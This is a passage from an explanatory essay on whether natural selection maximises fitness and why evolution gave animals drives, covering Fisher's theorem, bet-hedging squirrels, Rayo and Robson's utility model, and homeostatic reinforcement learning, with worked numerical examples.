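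The thesis is also compatible with very strong correlations between abilities and goals, because it is about what could exist, not what is common. In animals, natural selection shapes both. A junco could conceivably be very good at collecting pebbles and indifferent to seeds, but it would starve before it could breed.

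## Does natural selection maximise anything?

Natural selection gave juncos both their appetite for seeds and their skill at finding them. In *God's Utility Function*, an article drawn from his book *River Out of Eden*, Dawkins (1995) uses reverse engineering to try to infer what goal, if any, selection itself has. An archaeologist who dug up a slide rule could spread butter with it, but would infer from its logarithmic scales that it was made for multiplying. By the same reasoning, a cheetah seems designed to kill gazelles, but a gazelle seems designed to escape cheetahs, as though by a rival designer. A single designer who enjoyed blood sports might have wanted both, but Dawkins rejects that explanation.

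Dawkins defines a utility function as "that which is maximized", and argues that in both animals it is the survival of DNA. This explains some otherwise puzzling waste. Someone who studied wrens claimed that one wild male sang itself to death. Genes for so much singing will spread if females prefer males that sing, even though it helps neither the male's survival nor the species.

This is a looser sense of "utility function" than von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because nobody is choosing between gambles. It is also unclear what "maximised" means here. Dawkins points out that if all the trees in a forest stayed short, they would get the same sunlight and put far less growth into their trunks. But a slightly taller tree would then get more light and leave more seedlings, and selection would keep favouring taller trees until all of them were wastefully tall. The forest as a whole would do worse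 at each step, even though the genes that spread did better than their rivals.

### What Fisher's theorem states

Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of population genetics, published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. It states that a population's fitness increases at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness, a measure of how much its members differ in fitness for genetic reasons. Organisms that copy themselves exactly provide a simple example. Suppose half of them leave one offspring each and half leave three. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation the better type makes up three quarters of the population, so the mean is 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5. It has risen by 0.5, which is the variance divided by the mean. (The division is needed when time runs in generations; Fisher's own version used continuous time.)

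A variance cannot be negative, so the theorem seems to imply that mean fitness never falls. The American geneticist Sewall Wright read it this way. He pictured evolution as a landscape in which height stands for mean fitness and selection pushes populations uphill. Fisher rejected this reading and protested, in a passage reproduced in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011), that he had never written about mean fitness.

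Mean fitness can in fact fall under selection, as some invented numbers for the forest show:

| Share of tall trees | Seedlings per short tree | Seedlings per tall tree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Half | 6.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Almost all | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Tall trees always leave more seedlings than short ones, so they take over, and the mean number of seedlings per tree falls from 10 to 7. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection because the fitness of a trait depends on how common it is.

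Fisher's theorem still holds in this forest under an interpretation that George Price published in 1972. On his reading, it describes only the part of the change in mean fitness that would occur if every gene kept its initial average effect on fitness. When half the trees are tall, tall trees leave 9.5 seedlings each and short trees leave 6.5, so mean fitness is 8 and the variance is 2.25. The theorem then gives a rise of 2.25 ÷ 8 = 0.28. One generation later, 59% of the trees are tall. If both kinds still left as many seedlings as before, the mean would be 8.28, as the theorem requires. But the additional tall trees cast more shade, so both kinds leave fewer seedlings and the actual mean is 7.74.

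The dispute is whether the rise of 0.28 is the part of the change that selection causes. Fisher attributed the rest of the change to a deteriorating environment. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* explains that he needed something to offset the rise, because populations cannot keep growing and so their average growth must be about zero most of the time. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) adds terms to Fisher's model of the total change for new mutations and for selection that favours intermediate traits.

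Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, objects that selection often causes the environment's deterioration too. In the forest, the light got worse because selection made the trees taller. Attributing the rise of 0.28 to selection and the fall of 0.54 to the environment therefore splits one process in two. In sexual species, mean fitness can fall even if a trait's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is, because offspring inherit new combinations of genes. Patrick Moran built a model in 1964 that shows this with genes at two places in the genome. Birch's objection seems right to me about the causes, but it doesn't affect the theorem's mathematics.

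### Organisms that act as if they had a goal

A different claim is that selection produces individuals that behave as if they were trying to maximise something. *The purpose of adaptation* defends this as the real lesson of Fisher's theorem, and adds that organisms need not achieve the apparent purpose perfectly. Grafen (2006) argues for the claim more explicitly in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*. Inclusive fitness counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, weighted by how closely they are related. A bird shares half its genes with its own chick and on average a quarter with a full sister's chick. By this measure, it is worth losing one chick of its own to save three of its sister's, since 3 × 1/4 is more than 1/2.

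Grafen's argument connects Price's equation to the optimisation problem used in economics. In Price's equation, a gene spreads to the extent that its carriers have higher fitness than average. An optimisation problem is to find the feasible option with the highest score, and here the options are traits and the score is fitness. Grafen proves that if every individual has the best feasible trait, selection has nothing to act on and no feasible alternative would spread. The converse also holds. If individuals differ in fitness, each gene changes in frequency according to how closely it is associated with high fitness.

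This does not show that populations reach the best traits or stay there. Birch's main example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. In regions with malaria, it is best to have one copy, which gives resistance to the disease. People with two copies have anaemia, and people with none lack the resistance. The population settles at a stable mixture in which many people have two copies or none. Even if everyone had exactly one copy, half of their children would not. In other cases, selection goes in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors, where each type displaces the last without getting closer to an optimum.

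A mutation that gave resistance without anaemia could eventually replace the mixture in the population. Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its final one. Whether a population reaches the final stop depends on how often useful mutations occur and whether the environment stays the same for long enough. Grafen's proofs assume that there are no mutations, so they cannot show whether it will.

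They also assume that selection is not frequency-dependent. *Formal Darwinism* argues that under frequency-dependent selection, probably nothing closely related to fitness is maximised. A weaker claim is still true in the forest, where a tall tree has the best height given the height of its neighbours. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no individual can do better by changing only its own strategy. Individuals can be at a Nash equilibrium even when the population's mean fitness is at its lowest.

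The philosopher Samir Okasha asks when we can legitimately treat an organism as an agent with a goal. Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution* explains that Okasha separates this from treating selection itself as an agent, which he thinks often leads to confusion. Saying that a cactus grows spines in order to survive can be justified even though the cactus has no thoughts, but only if it has what Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its own fitness.

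Some genes break this unity. In certain flowering plants, genes in the mitochondria (small structures that supply cells with energy) make the plant's male parts sterile. Plants generally inherit mitochondria through the seed parent, not pollen, so these genes can gain from sterility while the plant loses a way of reproducing. One can therefore treat sterility as a goal of the genes but not of the plant. Wilson replies that almost every organism contains some such conflict, so unity of purpose must be a matter of degree, and it becomes less clear when biologists should stop talking about the organism's goals.

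Okasha concludes that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness, so biologists have to test it trait by trait. Birch suggests that when a trait looks close to optimal, biologists can infer that the special conditions for optimality probably held in its past. Gardner (2019) objects that Okasha focuses on whether the idea of an agent describes organisms accurately, when scientists should judge it by its testable predictions. These positions are compatible, because a biologist can predict a junco's choices by assuming that it maximises fitness, and drop the assumption if the prediction fails.

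### Independent and shared risks

Robson shows that, even for a trait with fixed effects, the average that selection favours depends on whether individuals run their risks separately or together. Suppose the main danger to squirrels is hawks, which take one squirrel here and another there. In a large population, good and bad luck cancel out within each generation, so a type grows in line with its expected number of offspring. If a given amount of food always leads to the same expected number of offspring, then expected offspring as a function of food serves as a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

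A hard winter, by contrast, affects all the squirrels at once. A simple average of growth over the years is then misleading, because yearly growth factors multiply. A type that triples in half of all years and falls to zero in the others has an average growth factor of 1.5, but it dies out in the first bad year. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and over many years the average of the yearly logarithms approaches the expected logarithm. So when everyone shares the risk, selection favours the type with the highest expected logarithm of offspring number. If there are both individual and shared risks, one averages offspring number over individuals within each kind of year, takes the logarithm of each average, and then averages those logarithms over the kinds of year.

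Robson illustrates this with squirrels that store nuts, following an argument by the economist Theodore Bergstrom. Gathering nuts is dangerous, so a squirrel that stores enough for a long winter survives the autumn with probability 1/2. One that stores only enough for a short winter survives the autumn with probability 3/4, but dies if the winter is long. Suppose that 5% of winters are long.

Squirrels that store little have 0.95 × 0.75 = 0.71 expected survivors each, against 0.5 for squirrels that store much. Yet the type that stores little is certain to die out eventually, because the first long winter kills every one of them. The expected number can therefore be very misleading. If every squirrel alive in spring becomes two by autumn, a squirrel that stores little has on average about 49 million descendants after 50 years, but there is a 92% chance that a long winter has come and it has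 none.

A third type does better than both. Each of its members stores much with probability π and little with probability 1 − π. (Here π is a probability, not a policy.) In a long winter, a fraction π/2 of them survive. In a short one, the fraction is

π/2 + (3/4)(1 − π) = (3 − π)/4.

If α is the probability of a long winter, the expected logarithm is

*g*(π) = α ln(π/2) + (1 − α) ln((3 − π)/4).

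To find the best π, set the derivative to zero:

α/π − (1 − α)/(3 − π) = 0, so α(3 − π) = (1 − α)π, and therefore π = 3α.

The derivative is positive below this value and negative above it, so it is the maximum. With α = 0.05, the best type stores much with probability 0.15. Over many winters, its numbers are typically multiplied by 0.64 per winter before spring breeding, compared with 0.5 for squirrels that always store much. If more than a third of winters are long, the formula gives a probability above 1, and the best policy is to always store much.

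A squirrel of this type that happens to store much has lowered its own chance of surviving from 0.71 to 0.5, so it isn't maximising its expected number of survivors. But the score in the simplest version of Grafen's argument is expected fitness relative to the population's average. When the whole population is of the best type, on average 0.7125 of the squirrels survive a short winter and 0.075 a long one. The expected relative fitness of each choice is then

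- store little: 0.95 × 0.75/0.7125 = 1
- store much: 0.95 × 0.5/0.7125 + 0.05 × 0.5/0.075 = 0.67 + 0.33 = 1

Neither choice does better than the other. Storing a lot of food is worthwhile because a squirrel that survives a long winter makes up a larger share of a much smaller population. So each squirrel can be described as maximising a score, but that score depends on what the other squirrels do.

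If human preferences evolved under such conditions, people should dislike a gamble more when others share its outcome. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, report laboratory experiments in which people treated shared and independent risk significantly differently, even when only the participants shared the outcome. This fits the theory, though people might have other reasons for treating shared losses differently. In the theory, the difference between shared and independent risk disappears if births and deaths happen continuously at rates that do not depend on age. It generally returns if the rates do depend on age, but shared risk is then not always worse.

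### Is selection itself intelligent?

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, selection has an impressive record, including eyes, wings and immune systems, but it is hard to say what goal it achieved. Sutton's test was whether a system is easier to understand through its outcomes or its mechanism. Someone who assumed that selection aims to produce the most seedlings would predict a forest of short trees. The mechanism is that whatever leaves more copies now becomes more common, which correctly predicts tall trees. Nothing in the process of selection represents a goal in the way that a thermostat's dial, set to 20 degrees, represents a target temperature.

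Selection also responds only to whether a gene's present carriers are fitter on average than non-carriers, whatever happens to the population later, as Birch explains. It resembles Legg and Hutter's crude learner at the bottom of the slide in this respect. If an improvement needs two mutations that are each harmful alone, selection works against the first one.

Genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is, can sometimes carry a population past such an obstacle. It is strongest in small populations, and it can make a slightly harmful gene common or eliminate a useful one. A single squirrel born with the best storing habit would have about a one-in-three chance of dying before its first spring, and if it died, the habit would disappear.

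We can still describe selection as a form of learning. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) treats the proportions of different types in a population as a probability distribution, like a learner's degrees of belief in rival hypotheses. This distribution changes faster the more fitness varies, when its rate of change is measured using information theory. This also happens in the forest, where the population "learns" to be tall while its mean fitness falls. So selection can accumulate information about what has worked without having a goal. A dog breeder who keeps only the fastest puppies uses much the same process to achieve a goal.

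### Good enough, and different

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon doubted in 1956 that organisms maximise anything. He wrote that they adapt well enough to "satisfice", which means accepting an option that meets some standard instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing junco would stop looking once it found a dish with enough seeds to last the night. This need not conflict with maximising, because stopping early may be the best policy when the time and energy spent searching are counted. Some animals come very close to the optimum, as Robson's great tits did. Simon's view is safest as a warning against assuming that every trait is the best possible.

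Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, extend Simon's idea from organisms to evolution. They argue that evolution has two engines. One improves fitness, and the other produces novelty without any objective. They describe three mechanisms behind the second:

- **New niches:** organisms escape competition by finding new ways of living.
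- **Coevolution:** organisms change their surroundings, which creates new problems and opportunities for themselves and others.
- **Minimal criteria:** a form of life needs only to be viable, not to beat every other form on a common scale. Grass and grasshoppers can both persist, and neither is the better solution.

Computer scientists have built search programs on these principles. Some of these programs keep an archive of varied solutions, including poor ones, because a poor solution may later lead to a good one.

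This explains the diversity of life better than a population climbing a single hill does. But the two engines may not be as separate as Hamidi and Deacon suggest. A computer program can reward a solution just for being new, whereas in nature a new form spreads by selection only if its carriers leave more offspring. If they do so by avoiding competition, they benefit from being rare, which is again frequency-dependent selection. Birch describes models in which such selection drives a population to a fitness minimum, where any slightly different variant does better, and the population then splits in two. Selection for fitness can therefore produce diversity by itself. Selection also depends on more than viability, because some surviving organisms leave more offspring than others.

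Hamidi and Deacon agree that evolution has no purpose, and conclude that it cannot be an agent. They trace agency instead to the first chemical systems that could repair and reproduce themselves. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting, whether or not anyone describes it as having a goal.

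## Why did evolution give animals drives instead of a wish for offspring?

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but a junco spends its day looking for seeds and warmth. Many people want descendants, but they also want food, comfort and sex for their own sake. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why evolution gave people these other wants. A rational animal could want only offspring and value food solely as a means to them, as people value money for what it buys. Evolution instead produced drives, internal states such as hunger that grow with an unmet bodily need and push the animal to meet it. A drive makes the animal pursue a proxy for reproductive success, something that usually accompanied it among the animal's ancestors.

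### Storing fewer numbers

An animal could do without preferences if it inherited a fixed choice for every pair of options it might meet. Robson compares the resources this would take with those a utility function would take. N foods form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs its own stored choice. A utility function needs one number per food, plus some machinery for comparing two numbers. With 100 foods, that is 4,950 stored choices against 100 numbers. Even if the machinery took as many resources as 1,000 stored items, the utility function would take fewer in total for 47 or more foods. The saving comes from transitivity. If seeds are better for fitness than berries, and berries are better than buds, the animal doesn't need a separate record that seeds are better than buds.

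Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, rightly objects that inherited behaviour need not work by comparing options in pairs. But an animal that stored a single ranked list and always took the higher item would already have a utility function in the choice-based sense. His point about resources is harder to answer. He distinguishes the resources needed to encode something in the genes, to grow the brain that carries it out, and to run that brain at each decision. A fixed response may take a lot to encode and very little to run, and nobody has added up all three requirements for either design.

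Economy explains why an animal would have such numbers, but not why they attach to food rather than to offspring.

### Too few offspring to learn from

A bird that cared only about offspring would have very little to learn from. It could try different foods and nesting places and stick with whichever gave it more young, but in a stable population a pair leaves only two surviving offspring on average.

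In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B has the odds reversed. An individual that doesn't know these odds tries each option once, commits to whichever did better, and picks at random after a tie. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Ties also have probability 4/9, and half of them lead to A, so the individual commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3 and to the worse option with probability 1/3.

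Leaving aside the trials, this individual expects 2/3 × 5/3 + 1/3 × 4/3 = 1.56 offspring, compared with 1.67 for one born with a preference for A. If the two types start equally common, the type with the inborn preference will be about twice as common as the other after ten generations. The inborn preference reflects the results of a great many ancestors, while the experimenter has only its own results to go on.

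Robson compares this to a chess program such as Deep Blue, which can search only a limited number of moves ahead. Because the search seldom reaches the end of the game, the program scores positions by the pieces left and where they stand. Programmers could derive these scores from many complete games by measuring how much each piece adds to the chance of winning. A queen matters only as a means to checkmate, but a program that scored only checkmate would have no guidance in most positions. Similarly, a taste for seeds guides a bird that cannot foresee how many chicks a meal will lead to.

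Animals with inborn tastes still have a lot to learn, because their ancestors couldn't know where this winter's seeds would be. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) studies how inborn tastes and learning work together in a two-armed bandit problem, a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds. Each arm yields varying amounts of food, and each amount of food leads to a certain expected rate of offspring. The individual alternates between the arms and keeps a running total of how much more utility one has given than the other. Once the difference passes a set size, the individual stays with the leading arm permanently. If the utility of each amount of food matches the expected rate of offspring from it, this rule does as well as any rule could over a large number of tries, whatever the odds. The individual can follow it without having beliefs about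 probabilities or keeping track of how many offspring it has.

The juncos' two feeding stations show why utility has to match fitness. Both stations give the same average number of seeds, so a bird that tallied seeds would settle on one by luck. On a mild day, four certain seeds may be better for fitness than the gamble. If so, a bird that tallied utility would usually settle on the constant station.

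Robson also proves a converse: any rule that reaches the evolutionary optimum for every possible set of odds must choose as if it had this utility function. If its choices implied a different curve, it would rank some pair of gambles wrongly. As Vromen points out, this result is only about choices, and a completely automatic animal with the right responses would satisfy it too. Better evidence that brains contain something like utilities comes from the monkeys whose dopamine neurons followed a curve that experimenters had inferred from choices.

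Vromen also doubts that early animals had the memory to keep such a running total. He suggests a less demanding rule, in which an animal stays with an option if the last result was satisfying enough and otherwise switches. An animal using this rule might switch back and forth forever, so he concludes that Robson has assumed utilities already existed and explained why intelligence is useful. The great tits did very well at a similar problem, which weakens Vromen's point about memory but doesn't answer the rest of his objection. Robson shows that a utility function would benefit an animal that already had one, but doesn't show the steps by which it arose.

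### Combining inherited and local knowledge

Rayo and Robson turn this division of labour into a general model. They describe natural selection as an employer who designs an employee's motives, which is a metaphor for trial and error over many generations. The model has five parts:

- *x* is the individual's action, such as how many seeds to eat before dusk.
- *σ* (sigma) is the state of the world, such as how much energy the night will take.
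- *y* is fitness, which depends on both *x* and *σ*.
- *s* is information about *σ* that has held steady over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food as a source of energy.
- *t* is local information that the individual picks up during its life, such as the look of the sky.

Selection sets the utility function based on *s*. The individual then observes *t* and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The best action depends on both *s* and *t*. Which utility function will lead the individual to choose it? There are four cases.

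| | Utility can depend on local information | Utility cannot depend on local information |
|---|---|---|
| **The individual knows *s*** | Case I: wanting only fitness works, and so does a complete set of instructions | Case II: wanting only fitness works |
| **The individual doesn't know *s*** | Case III: a complete set of instructions works | Case IV: wanting fitness plus the action itself works |

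In cases I and II, the individual has all the information that selection has accumulated, so it can simply maximise fitness. Real animals lack this knowledge. For example, nobody is born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system makes for healthier children, but such mates appear to smell good.

In case III, utility is 1 for the best action in each circumstance and 0 for every other action. The individual becomes an automaton with an immense list of instructions. Rayo and Robson consider this unrealistic too, though they note that people enjoy a cold drink when they are too hot and a hot drink when they are too cold. Drives such as hunger also change with the state of the body, so real animals lie between cases III and IV.

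For case IV, Rayo and Robson prove that a simple utility function leads to the best action:

*U* = *y* + *α*(*x*, *s*)

The second term, *α* (alpha), is a liking or dislike for the action itself. The proof assumes that the action has diminishing returns for fitness and that higher values of *s* and *t* both indicate a higher state, in which more of the action is worthwhile.

Suppose that the ideal number of seeds before dusk is *σ* and that fitness falls with the square of the error, so *y* = −(*x* − *σ*)². Ancestral experience points to 100 seeds, and the bird's own reading of the weather points to 60. If the ancestral information is three times as precise, the best estimate combines them with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, which gives 90 seeds. A bird that cared only about fitness would eat 60, because it has no access to the ancestral figure. The theorem prescribes

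*U* = *y* − 3(*x* − 100)².

At 90 seeds, the bird's own estimate counts against another seed at a rate of 2 × (90 − 60) = 60, and the added term counts in favor of it at a rate of 2 × 3 × (100 − 90) = 60. These cancel, so the bird stops at 90 without knowing anything about its ancestors' nights.

This also shows why caring about fitness alone fails. The fitness-minded bird eats 60 seeds whatever its ancestors went through, but the best number rises with the ancestral figure, *s*. Its choice is therefore right only if *s* happens to be 60.

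The weight on the added term is *λ*/(1 − *λ*), where *λ* (lambda) is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral information. The weight is 0 if that information is worthless, 3 in the example and 9 if *λ* is 0.9. Inborn feelings should thus be strongest where individual judgement adds least. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with hikers on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall. Hikers seldom have a good reason to walk up to a polar bear but have many good reasons to cross a river, so their own assessment matters more with rivers.

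Experiments on monkeys come closer to testing the theory. Monkeys have no inborn fear of snakes, but they quickly learn it by watching a frightened monkey. They are much harder to teach to fear flowers this way. Rayo and Robson extend the model to a second individual who sees what the first one did. If ancestral information is three times as precise as either individual's own information, the second should give the first one's choice a weight of 0.8 and its own information a weight of 0.2. Without ancestral information, each should get 0.5. So individuals should copy each other more when more of their knowledge comes from evolution, as the monkeys do with snakes.

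In the model, fitness depends on the action and the state of the world, so the same utility function can be rewritten without mentioning offspring. The formula therefore doesn't imply that every animal has a wish for offspring in addition to its appetites.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, reach a similar conclusion by assuming that individuals reason imperfectly. In their model, an individual estimates its chance of success if it accepts an option, such as a meal, and if it refuses. With perfect estimates, it would do best to value success alone. But if it always underestimates by 10 percentage points how much a meal improves its chances, a liking for eating that counts as much as a 10-point better chance of success corrects every decision. Mutation can easily make some individuals like carrots a little more than others, but building in knowledge of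 vitamin A and its effects is vastly harder.

According to Samuelson and Swinkels, an animal's liking for an action should cover only the part of the action's value that the animal fails to grasp. Courtship needs no separate reward if an animal already likes sex and knows how courtship leads to it. They also use the model to explain why cashews are harder to resist on the coffee table than in the pantry. Our ancestors could judge fairly well whether a hunting trip was too dangerous, but not whether famine would come next year, so it was useful for them to feel an extra temptation to eat food within reach.

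### Why satisfaction adjusts

The same meal does not always bring an animal the same pleasure, even if a taste for food stands in for the food's effect on fitness. In a 1949 experiment that Robson describes, David Zeaman trained rats to run for a small reward and then switched them to a large one. They ran faster than rats that had always received the large reward. Rats switched from a large reward to a small one ran more slowly than those that had always received the small one.

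Robson explains such shifts by the limits of perception. Someone using a voltmeter must first choose a range, because the needle barely moves if the range is too high and jumps to the end if it is too low. Suppose that a bird can sort options only into "good" and "bad", and has to choose between two drawn at random from the same distribution. If they fall on different sides of the threshold, it chooses correctly. If both fall on the same side, it guesses and is wrong half the time. When a share *F* of all options lies below the threshold, the chance of an error is

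½*F*² + ½(1 − *F*)².

When 90% of options fall below the threshold, the bird makes a mistake 41% of the time. The error rate is lowest, at 25%, when the threshold is the median of the available options (*F* = ½). So if the wood becomes richer, the threshold between good and bad should rise.

More thresholds allow finer distinctions. The best arrangement of N thresholds divides the options into N + 1 equally likely bands. Two options then fall in the same band with probability 1/(N + 1), and half of these cases lead to a mistake, so the error rate is 1/(2(N + 1)). Nine thresholds reduce it to 1 in 20. With very many thresholds, the utility of an option becomes its percentile rank. Four seeds would have a utility of 0.9 in a wood where nine dishes in ten hold fewer, and 0.1 where nine in ten hold more.

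A brain could find these thresholds without knowing the distribution. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022), in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*, propose that whenever an outcome falls between two thresholds, both move a small step towards each other. A single threshold moves up after every outcome above it and down after every outcome below it, so it settles at the median, where the two are equally frequent. If the aim is to maximise fitness instead of minimising the number of mistakes, a single threshold should be at the mean, because missing a large difference reduces fitness more than missing a small one. A slightly more complicated rule comes close to the best arrangement in that case. Robson and colleagues show that such rules would work, but not that brains use them.

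The same mechanism predicts the "hedonic treadmill", the tendency of satisfaction to return to its old level after circumstances improve. In 1998 David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and California reported similar satisfaction with life, although the Michigan students expected Californians to be happier. Robson and Samuelson (2011) argue in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* that this mistake may be useful. After someone moves, their satisfaction has to readjust to help them distinguish between the options now available. But a person who foresaw the readjustment would weigh the move wrongly. Selection can avoid this by keeping the expected satisfaction that guides a choice separate from the satisfaction that follows it. Robson and Robalino consider the evidence on reported happiness less clear than the neural evidence that utility adapts.

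### When the world changes

This kind of adaptation changes how good one amount of food feels compared with another. The drive doesn't depend on whether more food still leads to more offspring, so it continues even if that link breaks. In an essay on Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes human taste buds as adapted to near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and now operating in a world of cheap chocolate. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* suggests a test of whether taste tracks fitness. If it did, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

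Contraception separates a drive from its evolutionary effect more completely. In Rayo and Robson's formula, it leaves the liking for the action intact but removes the offspring that the action used to produce. They also point to the demographic transition, in which people's incomes rose and their fertility fell. If people wanted wealth only as a means to offspring, we would expect richer people to have more children. Falling fertility alone doesn't settle whether they do, since parents might have fewer children to give each a better chance. But that explanation works only if smaller families leave more descendants in the long run, and a couple who remain childless to enjoy a higher income will leave none.

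The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides concluded from such cases that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) explains that selection cannot adjust an animal's behaviour to suit a particular situation. Instead, past selection built the mechanisms that produce behaviour now. Some of these mechanisms pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. But Tooby and Cosmides think that none has maximising fitness as its goal, and that such a goal is probably impossible to build into any computational system.

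Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who sees people as fitness-maximisers would ask how the salt helps Susan to reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it matched the body's need for salt and how easy salt was to find in the Pleistocene, the period of the ice ages. Their question has a sensible answer even if Susan already eats too much salt.

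Other biologists and anthropologists held that evolutionary explanations should concern the present. Austin Hughes wrote in 1987 that appealing to past advantages was methodologically weak, and that a widespread behaviour should be explained by its contribution to inclusive fitness now. His worry is reasonable, because researchers can measure present reproduction but can only reconstruct past conditions. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, reply that a match between behaviour and present fitness itself needs explaining. Selection today can shape only future generations. An animal that behaves adaptively now does so either by luck or because its world still resembles the one in which its mechanisms evolved.

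They accept that treating organisms as fitness-maximisers can be useful for generating hypotheses. If they are right, though, these predictions should be less accurate in new conditions, such as when a junco eats from a garden feeder that never runs out.

### One utility function or many mechanisms?

Robson assumes that evolution fixed what people want and left them with a general ability to learn and choose. Vromen objects by drawing on evolutionary psychologists such as Tooby and Cosmides, who propose that the mind has many specialised mechanisms, each for a recurring problem such as finding a mate or avoiding predators, and each switched on by particular cues. Their best-known evidence is that people often fail a simple logic problem but do much better when it is framed as catching someone cheating on an agreement. On this view, the mechanisms produce preferences, which can change with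 experience, and an animal can behave flexibly by switching between mechanisms without using a general utility function. Vromen adds that Robson has no evidence that our ancestors competed with the simple automata in his models.

The historical objection stands, and it applies to most accounts of how minds evolved. But the two designs suit different problems. A specialised mechanism is quick and reliable when a situation recurs, while Robson's argument concerns new combinations of familiar goods, such as known foods in unknown places. An animal could use both, with specialised mechanisms determining how good each thing seems and a shared system comparing them.

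Some evidence suggests that people have a shared system. Robson and Robalino cite a review by Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach, which found that pleasures as different as food and music activate similar brain circuits. Robson and Robalino interpret this as a common currency for comparing unlike things. A junco that is hungry and cold at dusk has to choose between feeding and sheltering. It could weigh the two needs on a single scale, or it could follow a fixed rule that hunger comes first until it has eaten a certain amount. An experimenter could test which it does by making the food slightly worse or the night slightly colder and seeing whether the bird gives up some food for warmth or some warmth for food.

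## How do hunger, thirst and pain guide behaviour?

A junco constantly uses energy and water, and must replace both without eating or drinking too much. It must also keep warm. Homeostasis is the process of keeping such variables within narrow limits. A variable's setpoint is the value around which the body regulates it, which for human body temperature is about 37°C. Some corrections take place inside the body, as when a cold bird shivers. Others require behaviour, such as finding and eating seeds to replace energy.

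In 1943, the American psychologist Clark Hull based his drive-reduction theory of motivation on homeostasis. In this theory, an unmet need creates a drive, which makes the animal active, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before the drive fell. A hungry rat, for example, learns to press a lever for food because the food makes it less hungry. Defining reward as a reduction in drive avoids circularity because psychologists can measure a need, such as how much water an animal lacks, without watching what the animal does. If they defined reward as whatever animals seek, they could not then explain behaviour by saying that animals seek reward.

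Reinforcement learning also doesn't explain how animals assign value to what they sense, as Juechems and Summerfield point out in *Where does value come from?*. A program that learns to play a video game receives its score as a number, but an animal receives only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and its brain has to work out how good they are.

Hull's theory dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) describes three difficulties with it. Animals eat and drink before they lack anything. Rats quickly learn to run down an alley for milk to drink, but not for milk that goes straight into the stomach, although both relieve hunger. And a rat's need for food does not explain how it finds out where the food is.

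### Reward as a fall in drive

To deal with these difficulties, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, combined Hull's theory with reinforcement learning. They treat the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. The drive is the distance from that point to the setpoints:

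*D*(*H*) = (|*h*₁* − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*h*₂* − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *H* is the body's present condition, made up of levels *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as blood sugar and water.
- *h*₁*, *h*₂* and so on are the setpoints for those levels.
- *K* is what the outcome adds to each level. A drink adds water and no food.
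- *n* and *m* are constants that determine how the separate shortfalls combine. If both are 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal is short of food by 6 units and of water by 8. If its drive is the straight-line distance from its setpoints, the drive is √(6² + 8²) = 10. A drink of 8 units lowers the drive to 6, so the drink is worth 4. For an animal that lacks only the water, the same drink lowers the drive from 8 to 0 and is worth 8. A drink of 16 units would be worth nothing to the first animal, because it would leave the animal 8 units above its water setpoint instead of 8 below, and the drive would still be 10.

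In this model, hunger makes water less rewarding. This agrees with many experiments in which one need suppresses behaviour that serves another. Thirsty animals work less for food, and animals short of calcium have less appetite for phosphorus. The effect of hunger on water's reward depends on how the model combines the shortfalls. If the drive were the sum of their squares, a drink that removed a water shortfall of 8 would be worth 64 no matter how hungry the animal was.

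In the model, when *n* > *m* > 1 and the animal stays below its setpoints, larger portions are more rewarding, and a given portion is more rewarding when the animal is more deprived. Both properties fit experiments in which rats have to press a lever more times for each new pellet. The rats keep pressing for longer when they are hungrier or the reward is bigger.

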